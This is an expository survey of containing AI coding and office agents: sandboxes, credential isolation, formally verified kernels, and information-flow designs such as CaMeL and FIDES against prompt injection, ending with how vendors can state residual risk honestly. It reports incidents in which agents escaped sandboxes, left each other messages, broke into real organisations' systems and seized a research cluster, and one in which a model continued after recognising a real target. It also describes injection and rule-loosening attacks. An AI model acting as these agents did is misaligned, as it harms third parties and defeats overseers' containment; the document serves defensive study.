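A stronger method is to keep the keys out of the sandbox. Anthropic's argument is that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated", whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. The reasoning has three steps:

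1. Whatever leaves the sandbox depends only on what entered it and on chance.
2. If nothing that entered depends on the keys, replacing them with different keys would change nothing inside.
3. What leaves would therefore be the same with either set of keys, so it reveals nothing about them.

This gives the developer the information-flow property that a monitor of Schneider's kind cannot enforce exactly.

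Moving one file is not enough for the second step. The key must be absent from the project's history, from logs, and from the replies of servers the agent is allowed to contact. The agent must also have no tool outside the sandbox that can read the file.

But the project's tests may need a database key. NVIDIA suggests starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the current task requires, ideally short-lived ones that a separate service supplies on demand. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about sandboxes, describes Deno Sandbox, a product that goes further by giving the programs inside it only a placeholder for each secret. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret when a request goes to a destination approved for that secret.

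With this arrangement, an attacker cannot steal the key from inside the sandbox, as long as the destination never sends it back. They can still use the key through the agent for anything the destination allows, so the loss depends on the key's permissions and how long the session lasts. Claude Cowork limits both by giving the virtual machine a token with fewer permissions for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

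### What an approved destination permits

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its egress control allowed connections to them. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use these connections to steal files. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account.

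The proxy had checked the destination, found it on the list and let the upload through. According to Anthropic, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." P was true throughout, because no connection went to an unlisted destination, but the assumption about permitted paths was false.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations. Let F(d) be everything a program can do by contacting destination d, using any account. Allowing a set of destinations D then grants

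> the union of F(d) for every d in D

Anthropic had meant to let Claude contact its model, but it had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. On the laptop, the developer might allow the registry from which `npm install` downloads libraries, but registries also let people publish libraries. Someone reviewing an allowlist should therefore find out what each service on it can do, including for customers unknown to the reviewer.

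CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, makes the same distinction between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, a booking agent could call only part of a service but could act on anyone's reservations.

Anthropic fixed the leak by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to the company's servers. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make the server fetch content from elsewhere. The proxy permits roughly the functions that the user's own session needs.

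Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Only the virtual machine has that information, so Anthropic placed the proxy there. However, an agent with full control inside the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

Anthropic had also built the proxy that let the files through itself. The hypervisors, gVisor and the standard system call filters had been dependable across its products, which Anthropic attributes to years of attacks by well-resourced adversaries. It advises caution with custom components. This is reasonable, although the evidence comes from one company's incidents. The proxy also seems to have checked destinations as its designers intended, and a more widely used proxy with the same list would have let the files through too.

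### When the settings are wrong

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which the assumption about settings failed. To test how well its models can attack computer systems, Anthropic asks them to break into fictional companies on a closed network. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran some of the tests.

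Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had used the connection to break into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until July. A wrong setting can go unnoticed for a long time if most runs never use the route it leaves open.

Claude had not deliberately escaped in any of these cases. Anthropic considers them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had reason to believe that the systems were part of the exercise. With the network open, only the models' judgement protected real companies from the test. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued, while a newer research model eventually stopped. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI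 models, for an independent investigation.

OpenAI reported that its models, like Anthropic's, had reached the public internet from a misconfigured test environment at the same partner. Both cases are reasons to test a sandbox by trying to connect to the internet from inside it, rather than relying on a description of its setup.

Users can also be mistaken about their settings. If bubblewrap cannot create a sandbox on a Linux machine, Zed may run the command without one and show a warning in the tool's output. A developer who misses the warning will believe a guarantee applies when no sandbox is running.

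### When the isolation fails

The most serious failure happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company trained and tested models in sandboxes, many without internet access. To let the models install software, OpenAI gave them access to one internal package service, which had its own internet connection.

From May 2026, agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet. They also left messages for one another in the service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. In July, agents stuck on a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers. Other agents gained full administrative control of an OpenAI research cluster that supported its virtual machines.

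As in the Cowork leak, the first barrier to fail was the permitted service. In that leak, an attacker could misuse a legitimate function of Anthropic's servers, whereas bugs in OpenAI's package service gave the agents functions it was never supposed to offer. A developer who counts F(d) from a service's documentation will miss functions created by bugs.

OpenAI is now building network controls meant to prevent a single compromised program or supporting service from giving access to the internet. This applies defence in depth to the isolation. OpenAI also found that its existing monitors of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, had they been running on these tests.

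Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called the incident "a major security failure" in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. He argues that attempts to control such models are futile and that governments should focus on defence, because freely available models will soon have the same abilities whatever restrictions American companies accept. His argument is about limiting who can use capable models, and it does not imply that a particular sandbox must fail.

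In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says that this approach "won't work" and cites an experiment by the security company Trail of Bits with a version of GPT-5.6 specialised in computer security. The model escaped from ordinary virtual machines often enough to convince the experimenter that they are inadequate for such agents. The explanation given was the amount of code an agent can attack from inside the machine, which increases with even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display.

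According to a passage from the experiment quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the model froze the machine but did not escape from Firecracker, a hypervisor designed to expose as little as possible to attack. The experimenter thought the model might have escaped with more time, but that Firecracker was a much harder target.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI's engineering. He points out that an internal team saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it left in place an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Green also notes that OpenAI paused some training in September after another agent reached an outside chatbot.

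Green's larger concern is what separate sandboxes share. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that agents in different sandboxes left instructions for each other in the package service, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Personal agents belonging to different people could spread an attacker's instructions in the same way through email or shared documents, even if each sandbox enforced its own limits correctly.

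Others see mainly a failure of ordinary engineering. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI incident more of a containment story than an attacker story and argued that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Thomas Ptacek, also quoted by Willison, said an openly available model from 2025 could have made a similar escape with suitable software around it. He thought people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

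This reply fits the OpenAI case well. The package service was a single point of failure, staff missed early signs, and the company had monitors it had not switched on. The reply fits the Trail of Bits experiment less well, because most users of a virtual machine cannot find or repair unknown flaws in it. They have to assume the hypervisor is correct, which is a stronger assumption now that agents are better at finding flaws.

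This changes who the developer should include in A. An attacker who plants text on a documentation page may know nothing about hypervisors, but if the agent's model understands them and the attacker can persuade it to help, the attacker can use the model's skill. A guarantee that holds against a careless program may therefore fail when a capable model guides that program.

### Proving that the isolation is correct

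Engineers can replace some of this trust with proof. seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, compared with the hundreds of thousands of instructions that Anderson's panel considered impossible to analyse completely. Its developers have produced computer-checked proofs that the code matches its specification, and that a program can change only what it has authority to change and learn only what it has authority to read. The proofs apply to particular configurations and assume correct hardware and a correct start-up. They do not cover timing channels, in which one program reveals information to another through how long operations take.

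*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes running teams of agents on this kernel. Each agent and each tool has its own isolated area, and an agent can use a tool only if it holds a capability for it, like the ones Hardy proposed. In an example team that pays a company's suppliers, the agent that reads email can reach only the inbox, so it cannot make a payment even if an email contains an instruction to do so. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can complete a payment alone.

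On a standard set of prompt-injection tests, these limits reduced successful attacks from 48% to 7% without significantly reducing the number of tasks completed. In Alhindi's harsher test, where the attacker controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. The remaining attacks show that a kernel can work correctly and still not prevent the misuse of a permission. Alhindi notes that an agent allowed to approve invoices can approve a false one, and that agents can pass an attacker's text to each other over permitted links.

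The system's builder lists every permission in advance, and nobody can change the list after the system starts, so a reviewer can look for dangerous combinations across the whole team before it runs. This suits an agent with a fixed job, such as paying invoices, better than a coding agent, whose needs vary from one request to the next. The prototype ran on simulated hardware, and the proof of the software that sets up the permissions is unfinished.

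Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put formally proved isolation into commercial use. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a component that controls all access to the memory, processor state and devices of customers' virtual machines. AWS calls the resulting system the first formally verified cloud hypervisor and offers it on servers with its Graviton5 processor. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, Mure and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference on computer-checked proof, describes the verification. According to AWS, the models and proofs run to about 260,000 lines.

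AWS proved that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. AWS plans to extend the proof to other parts of the engine and to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

Such a proof would only address the flaws that Trail of Bits exploited if those flaws were in the verified part. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents at the first step, because they left through a service that the network settings allowed them to contact. It would not have prevented the Cowork leak either.

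*Airlock* (2026) instead assumes that an agent may defeat both its sandbox and the operating system underneath. It uses processor features that protect a virtual machine's memory from the rest of the computer, so that security rules and logs can survive such an attack. The processor's protections then become part of E. Proofs may also become easier to produce, since *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents to help verify a small teaching kernel.

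### Benefits and costs

A firm boundary reduces the need to ask the user about each command. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that allowed writing in the project but blocked the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Fewer prompts should also improve security, because people tend to refuse fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulate. Anthropic also publishes a container setup in which Claude Code can run without approvals.

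*SideKernel* nevertheless reports anecdotal evidence that most users of coding agents run no sandbox at all. The extra computing time is unlikely to be the main reason, because NVIDIA considers the overhead of virtual machines often modest compared with the time agents spend waiting for a model to respond.

Lost features are a more noticeable drawback. Code that Claude runs on the claude.ai servers cannot reach the user's own files and has no permanent workspace. Zed prevents sandboxed commands from changing the records kept by Git, the version-control program, so an agent cannot make a commit without leaving the sandbox. Some network tools fail even when the user has approved the destination, because they do not use Zed's proxy. On Windows, Zed can sandbox commands only inside a Linux environment.

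Each feature that a sandbox blocks pushes developers to make an exception. Anthropic moved locally installed tool servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because updates to the virtual machine broke them and partly because some of them needed access to databases on the user's computer.

Isolating an agent also makes it harder to monitor. Many companies install security software that checks each computer for suspicious activity. On a machine running Cowork, that software can detect the virtual machine but cannot inspect the programs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that must show auditors that it monitors every computer may therefore be unable to use the stronger sandbox.

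## Designs that prove limits on what injected text can do

A sandbox limits which files and servers an agent can reach, but an attacker can still misuse whatever access it permits. If an agent may send email, for instance, the sandbox does not check whether a given message should go to a given person. Some researchers have designed agents that enforce limits on individual actions like this, even when a model that reads an attacker's text follows all of its instructions.

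These designs use one or more of three ideas. The agent can commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, the software around the model can label each piece of data with its origin, and ordinary code can decide which data may reach which tool.

Programmers stopped SQL injection with a similar structural change. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sums up the history of such weaknesses as "detection lost and structure won". For agents, the software around the model has to provide that structure.

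Suppose the developer also has an email assistant and asks it to "send the notes to the person named in this document". The notes are private. The document names a colleague, Bob, but outsiders can edit it, and an attacker has added instructions for any agent that reads it. An ordinary agent would include the whole document in its prompt, and the attacker might get the agent to send the notes, or the keys in `.env`, to any address.

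### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, stores untrusted text in variables and passes only the variable names to the privileged model.

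The notes task would then go like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the document. The controller opens it and stores the text as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for the email address of the person named in `$VAR1`. The controller puts this question to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to send the notes to `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the address and sends the email.

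The attacker's text reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot act, so the text cannot add a step that opens `.env`. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can check that answer, for example against a fixed list of categories.

The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the notes to the attacker. Willison did not notice this problem at first, but he had other doubts and called the solution "pretty bad". The design is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into the request.

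### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out the problem with the address in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of the language Python. For the notes task, the program might be:

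```
document = open_document()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the person's address", document)
notes = open_notes()
send_email(recipient=address, body=notes)
```

CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. The address came from an untrusted document, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which might always allow the agent to open a document but let it send email only to trusted recipients. If the user's policy lists Bob's address as trusted, the email goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

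CaMeL's tags record a value's source and who may read it. Its designers call these tags capabilities, but the tags describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to a file.

### Labels and policies in FIDES

In CaMeL, the privileged model cannot revise its program after the agent has read something. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, plans one step at a time. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing the people who may read it. When the agent derives new data z from x and y, FIDES combines their labels:

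> label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label at least as strict as both. Data that combines two sources is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read it. For example, if Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Carol and Dan may read a budget, only Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES cannot determine which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the prompt. A single untrusted page would make all later output untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES puts data in a variable if showing it to the model would make the conversation's label stricter. The model may still open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks later actions that require trust.

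The agent can also ask a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, and a choice from eight options gives at most three bits. A policy may allow influence this small. For instance, the agent could learn whether an email contains a meeting request and then decide whether to create a calendar entry, without its planning model seeing the email.

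FIDES's policies combine two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take an action only if the decision to take it, and the details that matter, come from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

In the notes task, a trusted-action rule that covers the recipient blocks the email because the address came from an untrusted document. A permitted-flow rule allows the email if Bob may read the notes. Under that rule, an attacker could redirect the notes to Carol but not to an outsider.

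### What an injection can still change

The table assumes that the labels are correct and that the planning model never opens the document itself.

| Design | Can the injection add a step, such as sending `.env` to a stranger? | Can it change who receives the notes? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Yes | Yes, to anyone |
| Two models and a controller | No | Yes, to anyone |
| CaMeL, allowing only trusted recipients | No | To another trusted recipient, or to a stranger if the user approves |
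| FIDES with the trusted-action rule | No | No, but Bob does not receive them either |
| FIDES with the permitted-flow rule | No | To anyone who may read the notes |

None of these designs ensures that a message is true. If the developer had asked for a summary of the document, the attacker could have made the quarantined model write a false or empty one.

*CapLite* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the details of a planned call must match the user's request exactly. This stops an injection from choosing those details, but it would presumably also block the notes task, because the user's request does not contain Bob's address.

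If a plan has branches, an injection may also influence which one the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical screen. The planning model must prepare for many possible screens before seeing any, so its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's plans on simpler tasks. An attacker could not add a new action, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for handling cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy could do little to prevent this, because a click at particular coordinates has no fixed meaning that ordinary code can check.

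### What FIDES proves

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES's method of tracking labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls an agent makes in a particular run. Explicit secrecy requires the following:

> If d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data.

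If the agent made the same calls with different secrets, the public results would be the same, so the calls do not copy secrets into public places.

The property does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. An agent might use one tool if the notes mention a dismissal and another if they do not, so anyone who can see which tool it used would learn whether the notes mention one. Costa and colleagues decided against noninterference, a stronger property that would prevent this. They argue that it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, much like the rule in Schneider's example.

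The proof treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it also covers only one agent loop, although that loop can use any tools. CaMeL's designers argued from its design that it is secure, but they did not prove a theorem, and they demonstrated two ways it could leak information indirectly.

### Comparison with a reference agent

Noninterference is also too strict because some disclosures are intentional. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore asks what an injection adds to the disclosures the task already involves.

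Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, and the same monitor allows or refuses their tool calls, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Two runs leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the first run contains σ₁ and the second σ₂, the attacker supplies the same input to both, and the attacker observes different results. The real agent is relatively secure if this condition holds:

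> Whenever two runs of the real agent leak (σ₁, σ₂), two runs of the reference agent also leak (σ₁, σ₂), each starting with the same memory and trusted inputs as its counterpart.

The attacker may give the reference agent different input. Suppose an email tells the calendar assistant to send out the user's calendar, and the assistant does so. The attacker could have obtained the calendar from the reference agent with an ordinary meeting request, so the injection has revealed nothing extra. But if the email also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

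In the notes task, an attacker who can edit the document doesn't need an injection, since they can replace Bob's name with their own. The reference agent would then also send them the notes. The developer's request takes the recipient from the document, so a design can prevent the theft only with other information, such as a list of people who may read the notes.

Dongol's main result, the fence theorem, covers a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. If the monitor does this when the agent first reads untrusted text, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. If the monitor waits until the agent has also read a secret, an injected call can send the secret out before the tools are gone.

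In the notes task, the monitor would have to withdraw the email tool as soon as the agent opened the document, so Bob would never receive the notes. This is not a failure under the definition, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Developers therefore have to test separately whether an agent can still do its job.

Dongol also analysed simplified models of other defences:

- With two models and no labels, the quarantined model can copy private data into an answer that the agent then sends.
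- Labels like CaMeL's prevent this in one example, whatever the quarantined model does, but they also block the honest reply.
- The same labels fail if the agent sends one of two harmless messages depending on an untrusted answer, since the choice can reveal a secret. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, which Dongol has not yet analysed.
- If a user approves the use of a tool, an injected call can use up that approval first. Approving the exact message prevents this, although the timing of the message may still reveal something.

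Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, verified the theorems and all 25 example agents. Dongol produced the roughly 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs with the help of Claude Code. They describe a mathematical model of an agent and, unlike the proofs about seL4, do not show that any product's code matches the model.

### What relative security excludes

The fence theorem assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover a model whose compliance depends on a secret or on the monitor's refusals. The attacker in the theorem sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing, and a difference in the number of messages alone does not count as a leak.

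Dongol also excludes several problems from the whole framework:

- **Hijacking without a leak.** An injection that deletes the developer's files reveals nothing, so relative security does not count it.
- **Side channels.** These reveal information indirectly, for example through the load on a processor.
- **A faulty planner.** If the planning model misunderstands the request, both agents follow the same wrong plan.
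- **Agents without a fixed plan.** If the model chooses each call as it goes, there is no reference agent to compare it with. This excludes ordinary coding agents, including the one on the laptop.
- **Some tools and groups of agents.** The framework does not cover tools whose replies depend on what the agent asks, such as a search engine, or tool descriptions that contain an attacker's instructions. It also leaves out systems of several agents.

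A real product must meet further assumptions for the guarantee to hold. For example, every tool call must pass through the monitor, and displaying a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server. A new session must also clear everything the model retained from untrusted text, so an agent with long-term memory may not meet the assumptions.

The basic definition has a weakness too. Suppose an agent lets anyone guess a secret once and says whether the guess is right. If an injection made the agent reveal the entire secret, it would still count as relatively secure, because for any two secrets, some guess would distinguish them. Dongol defines a stricter version that excludes this agent, and the fence theorem also holds for that version.

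### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The best-known scores for these designs are 2025 results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Models and attacks have since changed, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

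*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a set of older attacks all failed in a November 2026 test, even without a defence, because the agent used a recent model. New attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, a filter that offers no proof, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor, a much smaller difference than the one in completed tasks.

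These designs seem to suit coding agents less well. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that write free-form shell commands instead of calling tools with clearly defined functions. An adaptation of CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate. An adaptation of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, reduced the agents' usefulness scores by 64% to 75% on three of four models. These results apply only to the adaptations tested, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that a command's text does not determine its effects.

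Most tests of these defences use attacks whose authors did not know the defence. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues reported an adaptive test of Progent, a defence in which a language model writes the rules for each task and may update them as the agent works. The attack tried to persuade that model to loosen the rules by presenting a harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved.

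| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent used a small, fairly old model, and the adaptive attack's gentler wording may have made it less effective against the agent itself. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of design. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES. Progent used about 15 times as many model calls as the undefended agent.

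The measured loss of usefulness also depends on the comparison. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such defences have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, but argue that this compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that real users would have to supervise. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could complete without human approval, assuming the unprotected agent had to ask before every consequential action. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, the unprotected agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and an improved version of FIDES called Prudentia 59.1%.

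This is a good argument for anyone who would otherwise rely on approval dialogs, because people rarely refuse them. Prudentia further reduces the number of questions by letting the user declare a whole document trustworthy, so the user can answer once for an email containing ten tasks instead of ten times. But if the user overlooks an injection in that email, Prudentia will treat the attacker's text as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users notice harmful requests, and they leave the design of suitable dialogs to future work.

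### Whether only such designs deserve trust

Willison regards even a defence that stops 99% of attacks as a failure. On this view, an agent with valuable access should rely only on limits that hold whatever the model does. Kolluri and colleagues consider defences without guarantees insufficient for security-critical work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend limiting what agents can do.

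The main objection is that these limits exclude much of what people want from agents. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions works whatever the data contains. By their count, about 43% of AgentDojo's messaging tasks and 44% of its banking tasks are data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions, as its designers intended.

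Critics also point out that someone has to write the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a problem report and then to summarise it. The first task requires permission to write in one comment box, and the second requires no write permission. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's tasks come from a user who may know little about security. Even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits to struggling with the access policies of Amazon's cloud service.

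Having a language model write the policy saves this work but makes the guarantee depend on a fallible model again. Labels can be wrong too. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the version of FIDES that Microsoft released treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Labels can also become too strict to be useful, because each model output inherits every restriction on its inputs.

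Moving the risk into a policy is still an improvement if the policy is short and stable. People can read, test and correct it before an attack, whereas they cannot list all the texts that would mislead a model. An assistant that only sends documents to a company's own staff might need only a few rules. A coding agent would need rules for nearly every task, and a rule that allows `npm test` lets the agent run whatever code the project contains.

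The developer could still use part of the approach on the laptop. A quarantined model could read the documentation page and choose the new setting from a fixed list. The attacker might make the model choose the wrong setting, but no text from the page would reach the coding agent. But the agent also would not see the page's explanations, which it might need to fix whatever the new version breaks.

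## How to state residual risk honestly

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and the developer's laptop has some even if a quarantined model reads the documentation page. Judging that risk requires knowing both how the controls fail, which the vendor knows best, and what the keys are worth, which the developer knows best. The vendor therefore has to describe how its controls can fail in a form the developer can use.

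A statement of residual risk is honest if a reader can use it to decide whether to deploy the agent and which safeguards to add if they do. A vendor can fail this standard without writing anything false, for example by describing its encryption and staff training accurately but not helping developers decide whether to keep real keys in `.env`.

### The parts of an honest statement

A statement that meets this standard has seven parts.

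| Part | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| What the control stops | Check whether it covers the harm they fear |
| Against whom | Compare the vendor's attacker with the ones they expect |
| Assumptions | Find out whether their own machine meets them |
| How the vendor tested it | Judge how far to trust the claim |
| Known failures | Add a control where one is missing |
| Worst remaining damage | Decide whether they could bear it |
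| What the user must do | Do it, or choose another product |

A security guarantee states what a control stops (P), against whom (A) and under which assumptions (E). A classifier has no such guarantee, so its test results matter more. The vendor should describe each control separately, because readers may otherwise assume the classifier is as strong as the sandbox.

The description of the tests needs the most detail, because success rates vary so much with the attack. The vendor should name the model, the version and the kind of task, such as coding or operating a desktop. It should also state how many attempts the attackers made, whether they adapted to the defence and how uncertain the result is.

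The vendor can describe the worst damage only in terms of what an attacker could access. It knows whether an attacker would get every file the developer's account can read, but not that the developer's keys open a customer database. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, so the same product can be much riskier on one laptop than on another.

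*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a structured record for agents, similar to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Its fields include the boundaries between trusted and untrusted input, the agent's tools, the actions that need approval and the agent's ability to act on outside systems. These fields would help a reader work out the worst damage the agent could do. To judge how likely that damage is, the reader would also need test results and known failures.

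### Three statements about the laptop

Suppose a vendor sells the developer a coding agent with a sandbox and a classifier. It could advertise them like this:

> Your secrets are safe. Our multi-layered AI security stops your credentials from ever leaving your machine.

Or its lawyers could prefer this:

> No system is perfectly secure. Use the agent at your own risk and follow security best practice.

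A useful statement is longer. The product and all the figures in this one are invented:

> Commands that the agent runs, and any programs they start, cannot open `.env` or connect to any server except the package registry. The operating system enforces both limits, so they hold even if an attacker dictates every command through a page or file the agent reads. They do not protect you from a person who can already log in as you. We assume that the operating system has no flaw the agent can exploit, that you have exempted no command from the sandbox, and that no other file in the project contains the keys. If the sandbox cannot start, the agent stops. Project tests that need the keys will fail. In November 2026 an outside company tested version 4.2 on macOS and Linux, using testers who knew the design and changed their attacks after each failure. In 3,000 attempts across 50 projects, no command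 opened the file. A classifier also checks each command, but it missed 60 of 500 attacks (12%, 95% confidence interval 9% to 15%), too many to rely on it to stop an attacker. Tool servers that you install yourself run outside the sandbox and can read `.env`, as can code the agent writes if you later run it in your own terminal. An attacker who controls the agent can still change or delete other project files, or upload them to the registry. If the sandbox fails, the attacker may get every key in `.env` and anything else your account can reach. You can reduce these risks by replacing live keys with keys for a test database and saving a copy of your work on another server before you start, and by reading the agent's changes before you run them yourself.

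The advertisement doesn't specify an attacker or any assumptions, so "safe" could mean almost anything. A developer who trusts the advertisement has no reason to replace the live keys, the step that would protect them most. They might also install a tool server without suspecting that it can read `.env`.

The disclaimer would be just as true if the vendor removed the sandbox, so it can't help anyone choose between products. Its advice to "follow security best practice" also leaves the developer to work out which practices matter for this agent.

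Each part of the longer statement could turn out to be false, and each affects a decision:

| The developer's question | Advertisement | Disclaimer | Useful statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a web page get the agent to send my keys? | No | Perhaps | Not through sandboxed commands, but possibly through a tool server |
| Should I leave live keys in `.env`? | No reason not to | Unclear | No |
| What should I add? | Nothing | Unclear | Test keys, a backup and a review of the changes |

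Two readers can reasonably make different decisions based on the same statement. The developer might deploy the agent with test keys. A hospital whose project folder contains patient records might refuse to deploy it, because the vendor admits that an attacker could upload project files to the registry.

The miss rate in the statement is the main evidence of how well the classifier works. The sandbox's protection depends instead on the operating system and the stated assumptions, and the 3,000 failed attempts mainly give some reassurance that the vendor has set up the sandbox correctly.

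### Words and numbers

Vendors often grade risk with words such as "low" or "unlikely", which people interpret very differently. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, described an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read the estimate thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

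Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how ordinary readers in 24 countries understood the graded phrases that the UN's climate panel uses to express probability. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the panel's numerical range beside each phrase.

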